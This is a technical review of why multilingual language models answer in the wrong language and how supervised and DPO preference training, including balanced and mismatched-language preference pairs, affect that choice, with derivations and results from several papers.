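Suppose a model that has just read an Arabic question has a 30% chance of starting its answer in English. If it does, the next word will probably be English too, perhaps with a probability of 95%, because it follows an English word. After a full English sentence, that probability might be 99.9%. The user then gets an answer wholly in English about three times in ten, although the choice of language was uncertain only at the start.

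Training gives models little practice in returning to the right language after a slip. During SFT, a model learns to predict each token of an example answer from the correct tokens before it. If the example is entirely in Arabic, the model never has to return to Arabic after an English word. When it writes its own answers, it predicts each token from what it has already written, including any mistakes. Zan and colleagues found signs of the same mismatch between training and use in translation. When the text so far was in the language specified by the tag, the model's internal states for different languages stayed clearly separate, even in translation directions it hadn't been trained on. When they gave it text in the wrong language, the states for those untrained directions overlapped.

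Zan and colleagues then trained the model further on sentences with deliberately wrong tags, penalising it for assigning them high probability. Off-target translations fell from 62.2% to 2.2%. This fits their explanation but doesn't rule out the possibility that the model had learned to ignore the tag as a shortcut, since the same training would correct that too.

A model can also switch languages partway through an answer, after earlier steps in the right one. *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that this happened often in models that answer from documents they have looked up. Many of the answers that switched languages were still faithful in meaning, so the models had understood the question and the documents.

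### Where in the network the language goes wrong

A language model computes each token in a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts the internal state it receives from the previous layer, and the final state determines the probabilities of the next token. To find where in this stack correct and confused answers begin to differ, Nie and colleagues used TunedLens, which estimates the tokens a model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. For prompts in Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese, they counted the English and target-language tokens among the ten most likely at each layer.

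In the early and middle layers, English tokens dominated whether or not the answer came out right. In the correct answers, tokens of the target language overtook them in the last few layers, while in the confused ones English stayed ahead. English's lead at the end is expected in the confused cases, because Nie and colleagues chose cases where the model was about to write a wrong token, usually an English one. The more useful finding is that the two groups don't separate until the last few layers.

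This analysis is only correlational. As *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) stresses, a tool may detect English in the middle layers even if the model doesn't depend on it. To test for a cause, researchers have to change the internal states and see whether the output language changes.

Nie and colleagues did this with neurons, small units within a layer that each add something to the internal state. They scored each neuron by how much it raised the probability of the wrong token at a confusion point, and found the highest scores concentrated in the last layers. They then set 100 neurons to zero and measured the share of lines in the right language, which was 35.7% before any change. The result depended heavily on how they chose the 100:

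| How they chose the neurons | Lines in the right language |
|---|---|
| Most often among the top scorers | 35.8% |
| Highest total score | 67.1% |
| Largest drop in score after multilingual tuning | 77.8% |

The first row works as a rough control, because switching off 100 frequently important neurons changed almost nothing. The third row is causal evidence that the neurons in that row help produce the wrong language, although earlier layers may already determine which language that is.

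The multilingual version had 98.0% of its lines in the right language. The edited model came within five points of it only in Portuguese, Chinese and Italian, and reached 40.3% in Korean, although Nie and colleagues describe the edit as matching multilingual tuning for most languages. The edit still worked fairly well, at 74.3%, on prompts from a different source than the ones used to choose the neurons. Its side effects were small on average, and average accuracy on a multilingual test of logical inference fell from 46.4% to 44.9%. However, accuracy on that test fell nine points in Vietnamese and rose six in Turkish.

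Newer experiments on other models support the idea that the target language appears late. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, copied internal states from successful runs into failing ones, layer by layer, to see how the output changed. In all three models they tested, a default towards English appeared first, in the middle layers. The content of the answer appeared one layer later, and the target language after that. They could read the late language signal clearly but had trouble changing it at the position where they intervened. *Tracing Multilingual Representations* similarly found that swapping one language's late features for another's made the new language much more likely, but getting exactly the right word usually took further changes.

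English seems to depend less than other languages on these late, language-specific parts. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) studied models that contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Some experts in the late layers serve mainly one language. When the researchers blocked those experts, the models often switched to a dominant or closely related language, but English answers stayed in English almost as reliably as before.

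## How can unbalanced preference data make the majority language the default?

While testing Fanar's Arabic–English model, Abbas and colleagues found that it occasionally failed to answer in the language of the question. They traced this to unequal numbers of Arabic and English preference pairs, and concluded that the model was defaulting to the majority language, the one with more pairs. They balanced the pairs between the two languages and added some whose rejected answer was in the wrong language. They report that these changes corrected the problem.

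### What the Fanar team did and didn't report

About four fifths of the Fanar pairs came from the public datasets UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and Nectar, which the team filtered for quality and for fit with Arab cultural and religious values. The other fifth were on-policy, meaning that they used new answers from the model itself. The prompts for these came from the team's fine-tuning data and from testers' questions that had received answers they disliked. Two judge models, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemma 2 27B, scored the new answers, and people chose the better answer on delicate cultural questions.

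The team also checked whether a Llama judge model could replace Arabic-speaking users in rating answers. They took about 700 prompts where testers had disliked the model's answer and the judge had scored it below seven. Other models wrote new answers, and the judge picked the best. Five or six people then rated the old and new answers without knowing the judge's choice, and agreed with the judge about 87% of the time. This was a fairly easy test, because the old answers had already been rated poorly by both the testers and the judge. It also doesn't show whether the judge would give a good answer a lower score for being in English when the question was in Arabic.

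The final set had about 250,000 pairs, split evenly between the languages. But Abbas and colleagues don't say how many pairs each language originally had, how often the model answered in the wrong language, or how many mismatched-language pairs they added. They also don't name the majority language, which was probably English, the language of all three public datasets.

They also report the two changes together, so nobody can tell which one worked. Four training runs from the same fine-tuned model would settle this: one with the original pairs, one with balanced pairs, one with the original pairs plus mismatched-language pairs, and one with both changes.

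*Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), the report on the next version, doesn't fill these gaps. It describes a larger model trained on 280,000 preference pairs. Five judge models scored the generated answers, and the chosen answer had to score at least one point higher than the rejected one. The team translated the public data it kept into Arabic, used two language detectors to remove anything that was neither Arabic nor English, and ran further checks for unintended language mixing, such as brief runs of Chinese. But the report's account of preference training doesn't mention the balance between Arabic and English pairs or the use of mismatched-language pairs, so it is unclear whether the team still used the earlier remedy.

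Even a test of the finished Fanar 2.0 model wouldn't isolate the effect of its preference pairs, because the team averaged the weights of three trained versions. Two DPO versions together made up 60% of the average, and one SFT version made up the other 40%.

### The DPO loss

The formula that DPO minimises, called its loss, shows what a preference pair can teach directly. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CroCo*, a study of preference training in several languages, write it as

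$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim\mathcal{D}}\bigl[\log\sigma(\Delta r_\theta)\bigr]$$

where

$$\Delta r_\theta = r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r), \qquad r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $x$, $y_c$, $y_r$ | A prompt, its chosen answer and its rejected answer |
| $\mathcal{D}$ | The preference data |
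| $\mathbb{E}$ | The average over all pairs in the data |
| $\theta$ | The weights of the model in training |
| $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ | The probability this model gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$ |
| $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ | The probability the frozen reference model gives to the same answer |
| $\beta$ | A positive number that developers set, which controls how far the model may move from the reference |
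| $r_\theta(x,y)$ | The implicit reward, which is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if less likely |
| $\Delta r_\theta$ | The margin between the rewards of the two answers |
| $\sigma$ | The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1 |

In the earlier example about Australia's capital, the probability of the chosen Arabic answer tripled and that of the rejected English answer halved, so the margin is $\beta \log 6$. It was zero before training because the model and its copy were identical.

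The strength of a pair's effect on the weights is proportional to $\sigma(-\Delta r_\theta)$, which starts at 0.5. After the sixfold change, it falls to 0.46 if $\beta$ is 0.1, the value Zhang, Basirat and Elliott used, and to 0.29 if $\beta$ is 0.5. A pair therefore loses influence sooner when $\beta$ is larger.

### Why same-language pairs don't train language choice directly

None of the papers named here gives the following derivation, but it needs only the DPO loss and the chain rule of probability. Suppose every answer has one main language, $\ell$. Its probability is then the product of two factors:

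$$\pi(y\mid x) = \pi(\ell\mid x)\;\pi(y\mid x,\ell)$$

The language factor, $\pi(\ell\mid x)$, is the probability that the model answers prompt $x$ in language $\ell$. The content factor, $\pi(y\mid x,\ell)$, is the probability that it gives answer $y$, given that it answers in $\ell$. If a model answers an Arabic question in Arabic 80% of the time, and 10% of those Arabic answers are the same sentence, that sentence has a probability of 8%.

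The reward for an answer splits in the same way:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\ell\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\ell\mid x)} + \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,\ell)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,\ell)}$$

In a same-language pair, $x$ and $\ell$ are the same for both answers, so the language term is too. Subtracting one reward from the other removes it:

$$\Delta r_\theta = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x,\ell)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x,\ell)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x,\ell)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x,\ell)}$$

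Suppose the question about Australia's capital has two Arabic answers, a chosen one that names Canberra and a rejected one that names Sydney. If the model's chance of answering in Arabic fell from 80% to 40% and nothing else changed, both answers would become half as likely, so the margin and the loss would stay the same. The pair trains the model to prefer Canberra to Sydney, but doesn't directly train it to answer in Arabic.

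If a dataset contains only same-language pairs, the language factor drops out of every margin regardless of how many pairs each language has, even with a million in English and ten in Arabic.

SFT is different. Its loss for one example is

$$-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = -\log\pi_\theta(\ell\mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,\ell)$$

and there is no second answer to cancel the language factor. Every Arabic answer to an Arabic question therefore trains the model directly to answer such questions in Arabic. This fits the finding of Marchisio and colleagues that SFT changed the language of whole lines more than preference training did.

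The language term cancels exactly in standard DPO but not in every related method. SimPO, which Abbas and colleagues tried but dropped because of lower benchmark scores, divides an answer's log-probability by its length. If the two answers differ in length, part of the language term remains.

So if unequal counts did cause the Fanar fault, they must have done so indirectly. Some of the pairs may not have been same-language pairs. Training on English prompts may have changed weights that the model also uses for Arabic prompts. Or DPO may have lowered the probability of both answers in a pair and made answers in another language more likely. The Fanar report doesn't test any of these hypotheses.

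### Stray pairs that favour the wrong language

A dataset may contain stray pairs in which an Arabic question has a chosen answer in English and a rejected answer in Arabic. Because the two answers differ in language, these pairs train the model to answer Arabic questions in English. They could come from on-policy sampling. If a model sometimes answers Arabic questions in English, some of its pairs will have one answer in each language, and a judge that scores only accuracy and helpfulness may prefer the English one.

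In a hypothetical dataset of 250,000 preference pairs, 1,800 have an Arabic question with one answer in Arabic and one in English. The English answer is chosen in 1,500 of these and the Arabic answer in 300. The 1,800 pairs are less than 1% of the data, but they could have a large effect because they are the only ones that directly train language choice on Arabic questions, and they favour English by five to one.

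If the answers in these pairs differ only in language, the loss is lowest when the odds of English over Arabic have grown by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1500}{300}\right)^{1/\beta} = 5^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.5, that factor is 25. A model that began by answering 1% of Arabic questions in English would end up doing so about 20% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the factor is almost ten million, and nearly every answer would be in English. Real training normally stops long before this limit. But the limit depends only on the five-to-one ratio, not on how many same-language pairs the data contains alongside the stray ones.

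If stray pairs caused the Fanar fault, adding Arabic same-language pairs wouldn't have corrected it directly, because 1,500 stray pairs would still have favoured English and only 300 would have favoured Arabic. Adding 3,000 mismatched-language pairs with the English answer rejected would have raised the number favouring Arabic to 3,300. Balancing could still have helped indirectly, for example if the team discarded stray pairs while rebuilding the dataset.

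#### Do judges favour English?

Some judge models favour answers in English. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on multiple-choice questions in English and 14 other languages. Each judge compared a correct answer with an incorrect one, with one answer in English and the other in another language, and was told to ignore the language. A judge was biased towards English if it did better when the correct answer was in English.

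Most judges favoured English when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, as in the stray pairs above, Aya Expanse 32B almost always favoured the English answer, while M-Prometheus 14B almost always favoured the one in the question's language. Prometheus 2's preference depended on the language. Telling a judge to ignore language makes sense in a test of bias, but not when building preference data, where an answer in the wrong language should be rejected.

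Zhou, Luo and colleagues also asked whether judges simply prefer text they find more predictable. Predictability explained part of the preference, but the language of the answer still had an effect after they controlled for predictability, especially in low-resource languages such as Yoruba.

Reward models can have a similar bias. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compared scores across languages and found a clear bias towards English in two reward models built on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

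Judges and reward models don't always score English text higher. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave four judges and four reward models the same questions and answers in 23 languages. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic were among the languages with the highest scores, and the reward models gave English the lowest. The judges' scores differed between languages by about 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale. Each question and its answer were in the same language, so these results don't show how the models would score an English answer to an Arabic question.

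The same study suggests how a dataset could become unbalanced by accident. The Fanar team used a single minimum score of eight for chosen on-policy answers. Zhou, Resck and colleagues found that with one cut-off for all languages, the share of answers a reward model accepted could differ by up to 43 percentage points between languages. Qwen3-32B, one of the judges used for *Fanar 2.0*, had gaps of about 30 and 33 points on the two question sets they tried.

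Not every scoring model has such large gaps. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott scored answers in seven European languages with a reward model whose preference training was only in English. The average scores differed by at most about 0.9 points between languages, while scores within a language had a standard deviation of about 6. They also found that each language appeared at similar rates among the chosen and the rejected answers. Counting separately for each prompt language would be an easy way to find pairs with an answer in the wrong language.

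They also trained a model on pairs much like the stray ones, with the prompt in the same language as the rejected answer and the chosen answer in a different language. Compared with the model before preference training, benchmark scores fell by 1.1 to 4.7 points in six of the seven languages. The Italian score rose by 7.3 points, which the researchers attribute to having few Italian tests with noisy results. When the prompt instead matched the language of the chosen answer, only the Italian score fell. The experiment suggests that pairs like the stray ones do harm, but it doesn't show that the model learned to switch languages, because the researchers didn't measure the language of the answers.

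### Weights shared between languages

A multilingual model uses many of the same weights for every language, so training on English prompts can change its answers to Arabic ones. Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, measured such effects with Aya 23 8B, a model for 23 languages. They trained it with DPO on answers to 50,000 English prompts, then had GPT-4 Turbo compare the trained model's answers with the original's. In the 22 languages with no preference data, the trained model won 42.9% of the comparisons and lost 40.9%, and the rest were ties. RLOO, an online method that samples and scores new answers during training, had a larger effect, with 46.3% wins and 39.3% losses.

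English preference data can therefore affect answers in other languages, and in this case it improved them slightly. But the judge compared the quality of the answers, and Dang and colleagues didn't report how often the model changed language.

The Command R experiment by Marchisio and colleagues comes closer, because it did measure language. On monolingual prompts, English preference training after English SFT slightly raised the share of answers with lines in the wrong language. Stray pairs with prompts in other languages are an unlikely cause, because the data should have been entirely English. Something the model learned from English prompts probably carried over to other languages. This is the best evidence that shared weights have an effect, but it comes from one model, and the Arabic score didn't fall at this stage.

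Still, why would English same-language pairs make English more likely, if the language factor cancels? A simplified model shows one way, though again the derivation doesn't come from any of these papers. Suppose that a single weight $b$ raises the score of every English token, whatever the prompt. For an answer in English, a small increase in $b$ changes the log-probability at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial b} = \sum_t (1-p_t)$$

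where $p_t$ is the total probability the model gives to English tokens at position $t$. The first token contributes equally to both answers, because both follow the same prompt. But a longer answer has more positions at which the model could slip into another language, so it gains more from a higher $b$.

If the model gives non-English tokens a probability of 0.1% at every position, and the chosen answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one 200, these probabilities sum to 0.3 for the chosen answer and 0.2 for the rejected one. Training on this pair therefore raises $b$ slightly. This is consistent with the cancellation because $b$ affects both the content factor and the language factor. A higher $b$ also makes the model more likely to answer an Arabic question in English.

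Arabic pairs would raise a similar weight for Arabic tokens. If there were four times as many English pairs, otherwise similar, they would push the English weight up four times as much. Here the ratio of pairs matters even when all of them are same-language pairs, and balancing the data would help directly. But a real network has no single weight for English, and the effect would reverse if the chosen answers were usually shorter than the rejected ones. None of the experiments above tested whether the effect is large enough to matter.

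### When both answers become less likely

The DPO margin can grow even if the chosen answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer loses proportionally more. In an Arabic same-language pair, for example, the chosen answer might fall from 2% to 1% and the rejected one from 4% to 0.5%. The chosen answer is then half as likely as before and the rejected one an eighth as likely, so the margin has risen to $\beta\log 4$. The two answers together have lost 4.5 percentage points of probability, which must go to other answers, and the loss for this pair is the same whether those answers are in Arabic or English.

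This mechanism doesn't explain the Fanar fault well, because it takes probability away from the language of the training pairs. If most pairs were English, English questions should have been the most affected. For Arabic questions to get English answers, something else would have to move the lost probability to English, such as a bias left by pretraining. That could happen with balanced data too.

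A fall in both probabilities seems a better explanation for stray words, and Marchisio and colleagues proposed it to explain them. In their multilingual version of Command R, preference training led to more stray words but not more lines in the wrong language.

### An experiment that varied the ratio

In *SambaLingo*, Csaki, Li and colleagues (2024) adapted Llama 2 to nine languages, one at a time. For Arabic and Hungarian, they tried four ratios of English to target-language preference data. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of the model trained on equal amounts of both. The table gives the win rates, and the last row is 50% because it compares that model with itself.

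| English to target language | Arabic | Hungarian |
|---|---|---|
| 100:1 | 30.4% | 39.3% |
| 10:1 | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| 10:3 | 34.6% | 45.8% |
| 1:1 | 50% | 50% |

Equal amounts of data gave the best results in both languages, and the difference was larger in Arabic. But the researchers kept the amount of English fixed and reduced the other language, so the Arabic model at 100:1 had only a hundredth as much Arabic preference data as the one at 1:1. Its answers could be worse because English dominated or because it had so little Arabic to learn from. Tripling the Arabic data from 10:1 to 10:3 also made no real difference.

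Dang and colleagues instead kept the total fixed at 50,000 prompts. When they spread these over all 23 languages rather than using only English, the average DPO win rate against the original model rose from 43.3% to 47.0%. A simple shortage of data is therefore a less likely explanation, although the amount in each language still changed.

Both experiments measured the quality of answers, not their language. A judge may have marked down English answers to Arabic questions, so language mismatches could account for some of the lower win rates, but neither paper reports how often they occurred.

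Csaki and colleagues left Llama 2's own chat version out of their comparisons because it answered in English when users wrote in the target language. But they didn't report the same fault in their final models, which they trained on preference data with a 10:1 ratio of English to the target language. This is weak evidence that English-heavy preference data needn't make English the default, at least after SFT on equal amounts of both languages, which their models had.

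Balanced data doesn't guarantee that a model will answer in the right language. DictaLM 2.0, a Hebrew–English model, switched languages even though its data were nearly balanced. Models can also drift towards languages other than English, as Oh and colleagues found when post-training moved models towards Korean.

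## How are mismatched-language pairs built, and what do they teach?

The Hebrew–English model DictaLM 2.0 shows why balanced preference data may not be enough. Shmidman, Shmidman and colleagues (2024, *Adapting LLMs to Hebrew*) built it by further pretraining Mistral 7B on about 100 billion tokens each of Hebrew and English. For preference training, they used their own base model to translate all of UltraFeedback, an English dataset that the Fanar team also used, into Hebrew. They then combined the two versions, so there was one Hebrew pair for every English one. The model still sometimes switched languages within a conversation.

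The team then added pairs in which the chosen and rejected answers differed only in language. They drew these from their fine-tuning data, in both Hebrew and English, which made up about 10% of the final preference data. Much of the material probably existed in both languages already, because the team had translated 220,000 English dialogues into Hebrew for fine-tuning.

Balance alone evidently didn't keep this model in the right language. That fits the earlier derivation, because translating a same-language pair only produces another same-language pair, and the language factor cancels in both. But there is little evidence that the added pairs solved the problem. Shmidman and colleagues give no rate of switching before or after, and they don't say whether the switching first appeared after SFT or after a trial run of preference training. GPT-4 scored summaries of 75 Hebrew news articles,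 and preference training as a whole raised the average relevance score from 7.45 to 8.1 out of ten, but this doesn't isolate the effect of the added pairs.

The team also did not test whether 10% was the right amount. An experiment on a subtler choice, between varieties of one language, suggests that the amount can matter a lot. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) started with 120,000 ordinary preference pairs for a small model, OLMo 2 1B, and added pairs that reward answering in the user's own variety. Adding 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 pairs had almost no effect. Adding 60,000, a third of the resulting total, had a visible effect, but it varied widely between training runs. Hebrew and English differ far more than two varieties of one language, so a model may need fewer pairs to learn to choose between them.

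### The language factor no longer cancels

Suppose the question is in Arabic, the chosen answer is in Arabic ($a$) and the rejected answer is in English ($e$). Splitting each answer's probability into a language factor and a content factor, as before, gives the margin

$$\Delta r_\theta = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(e\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e\mid x)}\right] + \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x,a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x,a)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x,e)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x,e)}\right]$$

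The first bracket measures how much training has raised the log-odds of Arabic over English (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities). The margin of a same-language pair lacks this bracket. The second bracket compares the content of the two answers. This derivation, like the earlier ones, doesn't come from any of the papers.

Suppose a model answers Arabic questions in Arabic with probability 0.9 and in English with probability 0.1, and training raises the log-odds of Arabic by 3 but changes nothing else. The odds of Arabic rise from 9:1 to about 181:1. The table shows how this changes the loss when $\beta$ is 0.1, a common value, and when it is 0.01, the value used for DictaLM 2.0.

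| | Before training | After, $\beta = 0.1$ | After, $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an Arabic answer | 0.9 | 0.9945 | 0.9945 |
| Margin, $\Delta r_\theta$ | 0 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Loss, $-\log\sigma(\Delta r_\theta)$ | 0.693 | 0.554 | 0.678 |
| Strength of the pair's push, $\sigma(-\Delta r_\theta)$ | 0.5 | 0.426 | 0.493 |

In both cases, English answers fall from one in ten to about one in 180. At the lower $\beta$ the loss barely changes, but the pair doesn't teach less, because its push on the model barely weakens either. The log-odds would have to rise by about 11 to halve the initial push when $\beta$ is 0.1, and by about 110 when it is 0.01. With DictaLM's setting, the loss therefore does almost nothing to limit how far the model moves. That depends instead on the learning rate and the amount of training, and the team used a low learning rate and a single pass through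 the data.

The last row of the table also suggests why such pairs could help with a fault that is already rare. When SFT trains a model on an Arabic answer, it pushes the log-odds in proportion to the remaining chance of an English answer. That chance falls from 0.1 to 0.0055 in this example, so the push from SFT becomes 18 times weaker. The push from the DPO pair weakens by only about 15%, even at the higher $\beta$. DPO therefore keeps penalising English answers after they have become rare, which may remove the last few errors but also makes it easier to overcorrect.

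### Why the pairs should run in both directions

A complete set for two languages needs pairs like both of these:

| | Arabic question | English question |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | كم يوماً يبقى الأرز المطبوخ صالحاً في الثلاجة؟ | How many days does cooked rice stay good in the fridge? |
| Chosen answer | يبقى الأرز المطبوخ صالحاً من ثلاثة إلى أربعة أيام. | Cooked rice stays good for three to four days. |
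| Rejected answer | Cooked rice stays good for three to four days. | يبقى الأرز المطبوخ صالحاً من ثلاثة إلى أربعة أيام. |

If the data contained only pairs like the one on the left, every chosen answer would be in Arabic and every rejected one in English. The model could then reduce the loss by preferring Arabic whatever the question. Translation models learned the same kind of shortcut when all their Chinese training sentences came with English translations.

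To see how the second direction removes the shortcut, suppose training can add $b$ to the log-odds of an Arabic answer regardless of the question, and $c$ to the log-odds of answering in the question's language. The language part of the margin is then $\beta(c+b)$ for Arabic questions and $\beta(c-b)$ for English ones.

With Arabic questions only, raising $b$ lowers the loss as much as raising $c$. If the model learns $b = 3$ and nothing else, the loss falls to 0.554 as before, but a model that used to answer 1% of English questions in Arabic now does so about 17% of the time. With equal numbers of pairs in both directions, the same change would raise the loss on the English questions to 0.854. The average would then be 0.704, which is worse than the starting loss of 0.693. For any value of $c$, the average loss is lowest when $b$ is zero, so the model can lower it only by learning to follow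 the language of the question.

*Cross-Lingual Optimization for Language Transfer in Large Language Models* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) also builds its pairs in both directions. Its method, CLO, adapts a mainly English model to another language using machine translations of English prompts and answers. When the prompt is in the new language, training rewards the translated answer over the English original, which should make the model express in the new language what it already knows from English. When the prompt is in English, training rewards the original over the translation, so the model keeps answering English prompts in English.

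A model that supports more than two languages can answer a prompt in more than one wrong language, so its training pairs have more mismatches to cover. If the rejected answers to Arabic prompts are all in English, a model for Arabic, English and French gets no direct training against answering Arabic prompts in French.

### How the loss can fall without fixing the language

DPO does not force the model to raise the margin through its first bracket. Suppose the model still answers 10% of Arabic questions in English, but words those answers differently, so that the particular English answer in the pair is now 20 times rarer among them. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the margin rises by 0.3 and the loss falls to 0.554, just as it did when the model switched to Arabic, but the user gets English as often as before. In a long answer, a small change to each token is enough to do this. If each of 150 tokens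 becomes 2% less likely, the whole answer becomes about 20 times less likely. The choice of language, by contrast, depends mostly on the first few tokens.

The probability can also go to a third language. Arabic might fall from 90% to 45% and English from 10% to 0.25%, with the rest going to French. The ratio of Arabic to English has again grown 20-fold, so the loss is the same, but most answers are now in the wrong language. This is an extreme case, but *Rethinking DPO* (2025) gives a reason why training may concentrate on pushing the rejected answer down. The logarithm magnifies changes in small probabilities, so the rejected answer can come to dominate the training as it becomes rarer.

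Developers therefore can't take a falling loss as evidence that the model has learned to choose the right language. They have to sample answers and check which language they are in.

Pairs whose answers differ only in language also teach little about quality, for a similar reason. If training makes the model better at expressing a given answer in both languages, the two improvements cancel. *Language Chain in Alignment* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this in Llama 3 8B trained with CLO. On preference pairs the model hadn't seen, the gap between the implicit rewards of the good and bad answers was almost the same as after SFT alone, and in Indonesian it was narrower. The good answers had hardly become more likely either. This comparison didn't measure whether the pairs achieved their main purpose, which is to make the model answer in the right language more often.

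Adding an SFT loss on the chosen answer can limit these problems, because that loss falls only if the answer becomes more likely. Lee, Hong and colleagues add it for answers in the new language but not for English ones. When they included the English answers too, Llama 3 8B's win rate in Swahili against a model trained with ordinary SFT fell from 83.0% to 74.5%. They conclude that the extra English training had biased the model towards English.

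Lee, Kim and colleagues instead train on language and quality together. For each prompt in the target language, they rank four answers from best to worst:

1. the good answer in the target language
2. the good answer in English
3. the bad answer in the target language
4. the bad answer in English

The ranking implies six comparisons. Three favour the target language, two are between answers in the same language, and one ranks a good English answer above a bad answer in the target language, much like the stray pairs described earlier. Weighting all six equally noticeably lowered the win rates, which the researchers attribute to a bias towards English.

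### Where the rejected answer comes from

The DPO loss depends on the ratio by which an answer's probability changes. Reducing an English answer's probability from one in ten to one in 200 therefore lowers the loss exactly as much as reducing it from one in a million to one in 20 million. Only the first change matters to users, so the rejected answer should be one that the model might actually give. The four main ways of obtaining rejected answers differ in how well they meet this condition.

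**Translating the chosen answer** takes few resources, and it isolates language better than the other methods because the two answers otherwise say the same thing. But the model's own English answers may look quite different from the translation, and translation errors can affect what the model learns from the pair. In CLO, a fairly small translation model wrote all the answers in the new language, so the pairs with prompts in that language reward the translation model's clumsy phrasing as well as the choice of language, though Lee, Hong and colleagues found few major errors when they inspected the data by hand.

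Translated pairs also need filtering. If a user asks in Hebrew for an English translation, the right answer is in English, but a program that always rejects English after a Hebrew prompt would reject it. Anyone who builds pairs from fine-tuning data faces this risk. The DictaLM team built pairs this way from a set that included 25,000 translation dialogues, and they don't say whether they left these out of the pairs.

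**Sampling the model's own errors** produces the most realistic rejected answers. Developers ask the model the same question several times, identify the language of each answer, and pair a right-language answer with a wrong-language one. This is difficult with good models because they rarely make the mistake. If a model answers Arabic prompts in English 10% of the time, four samples per prompt include both languages for about 34% of prompts. At a 1% error rate, that falls to about 4%, and even 64 samples per prompt raise it to only about 47%.

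How developers rank the samples also determines what the pairs teach. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) sampled four answers to each prompt and ranked them by a score combining a judge's ratings, length and the language of the model's reasoning. This gave 12,204 pairs for the smaller of two models. Because the score depends on several qualities, both answers in a pair can be in the same language.

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott tested how much it matters, for preference training in general, that the answers come from the model being trained. They used the model EuroLLM-9B and benchmarks in seven languages. Scores rose in five languages after multilingual training on the model's own answers, and in four after training on another model's answers. The researchers see this as strong support for using a model's own (on-policy) answers, but the difference in these figures is small. The other model was also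 only a third of the size, so its answers may simply have been worse.

**Telling the model to use the wrong language** produces wrong-language answers even when the model rarely makes this error on its own. Developers add "answer in English" to an Arabic question, sample an answer to use as the rejected one, and delete the instruction before training. Leaving it in would teach the model to disobey it. The rejected answer is in the model's own words, although the model might have written something else if it had drifted into English without being told to. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), a report on DictaLM's successor, describes a similar use of temporary language instructions.

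**Inserting foreign words** into a good answer makes a same-language pair, since an Arabic answer with a few English words is still mainly in Arabic. Such pairs can teach a model to avoid stray foreign words but don't directly teach it which language to answer in. Words inserted at random are also easy to recognise as errors, and the model may already have been unlikely to write them in those places.

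#### Nile-Chat's pairs for mixed language

*Nile-Chat* (Shang, Abdine and colleagues, 2025) used more natural examples to address language mixing in an Egyptian Arabic model. After SFT, the model put too much English into its Arabic answers, even when the prompt was entirely in Arabic. The team searched its fine-tuning data for prompts that contained at least one English word but were less than 35% English, excluding code, maths and safety. Anthropic's Claude then wrote new answers in everyday Egyptian Arabic, with instructions to keep English for words that Egyptians normally say in English, such as "WiFi" and "meeting".

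This approach preserves natural mixing, which a rule against all foreign words would penalize. But the prompts cover only part of the problem, because they all contain English and the team had also seen excessive mixing on prompts without any. The answers in each pair also differ in more than their use of English. The instructions given to Claude asked for slang and jokes and ruled out formal Arabic, introductions and Markdown formatting, so the model could learn to prefer a chatty style and still mix languages too much. None of the paper's benchmarks measures how often the model mixed languages too much before or after training.

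The rejected answers in this set came from the fine-tuning data, not the model. Shang and colleagues used the model's own answers as rejected examples for two other faults, refusing harmless requests and ignoring instructions about length or tone. To correct the latter, they wrote 1,000 prompts, rejected the model's poor answers and had Claude write better ones. The same procedure would work for language mismatch if the chosen and rejected answers were otherwise of similar quality. If Claude's answers were also much better, the model could reduce the loss by learning from the difference in quality instead of the difference in language.

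### Should the prompt match the chosen answer?

Multilingual datasets don't always ensure that the prompt is in the language of the chosen answer, though this seems like an obvious requirement. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott tested the two versions described earlier, in which the prompt's language matched either the chosen or the rejected answer, and a third in which they picked it at random. The table shows how EuroLLM-9B's average benchmark scores changed with each version.

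| Language | Prompt matches chosen | Random | Prompt matches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.1 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| German | +1.2 | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| English | +0.3 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Spanish | +0.9 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| French | +0.8 | −2.5 | −4.7 |
| Italian | −1.3 | +3.6 | +7.3 |
| Dutch | 0.0 | −2.6 | −2.8 |

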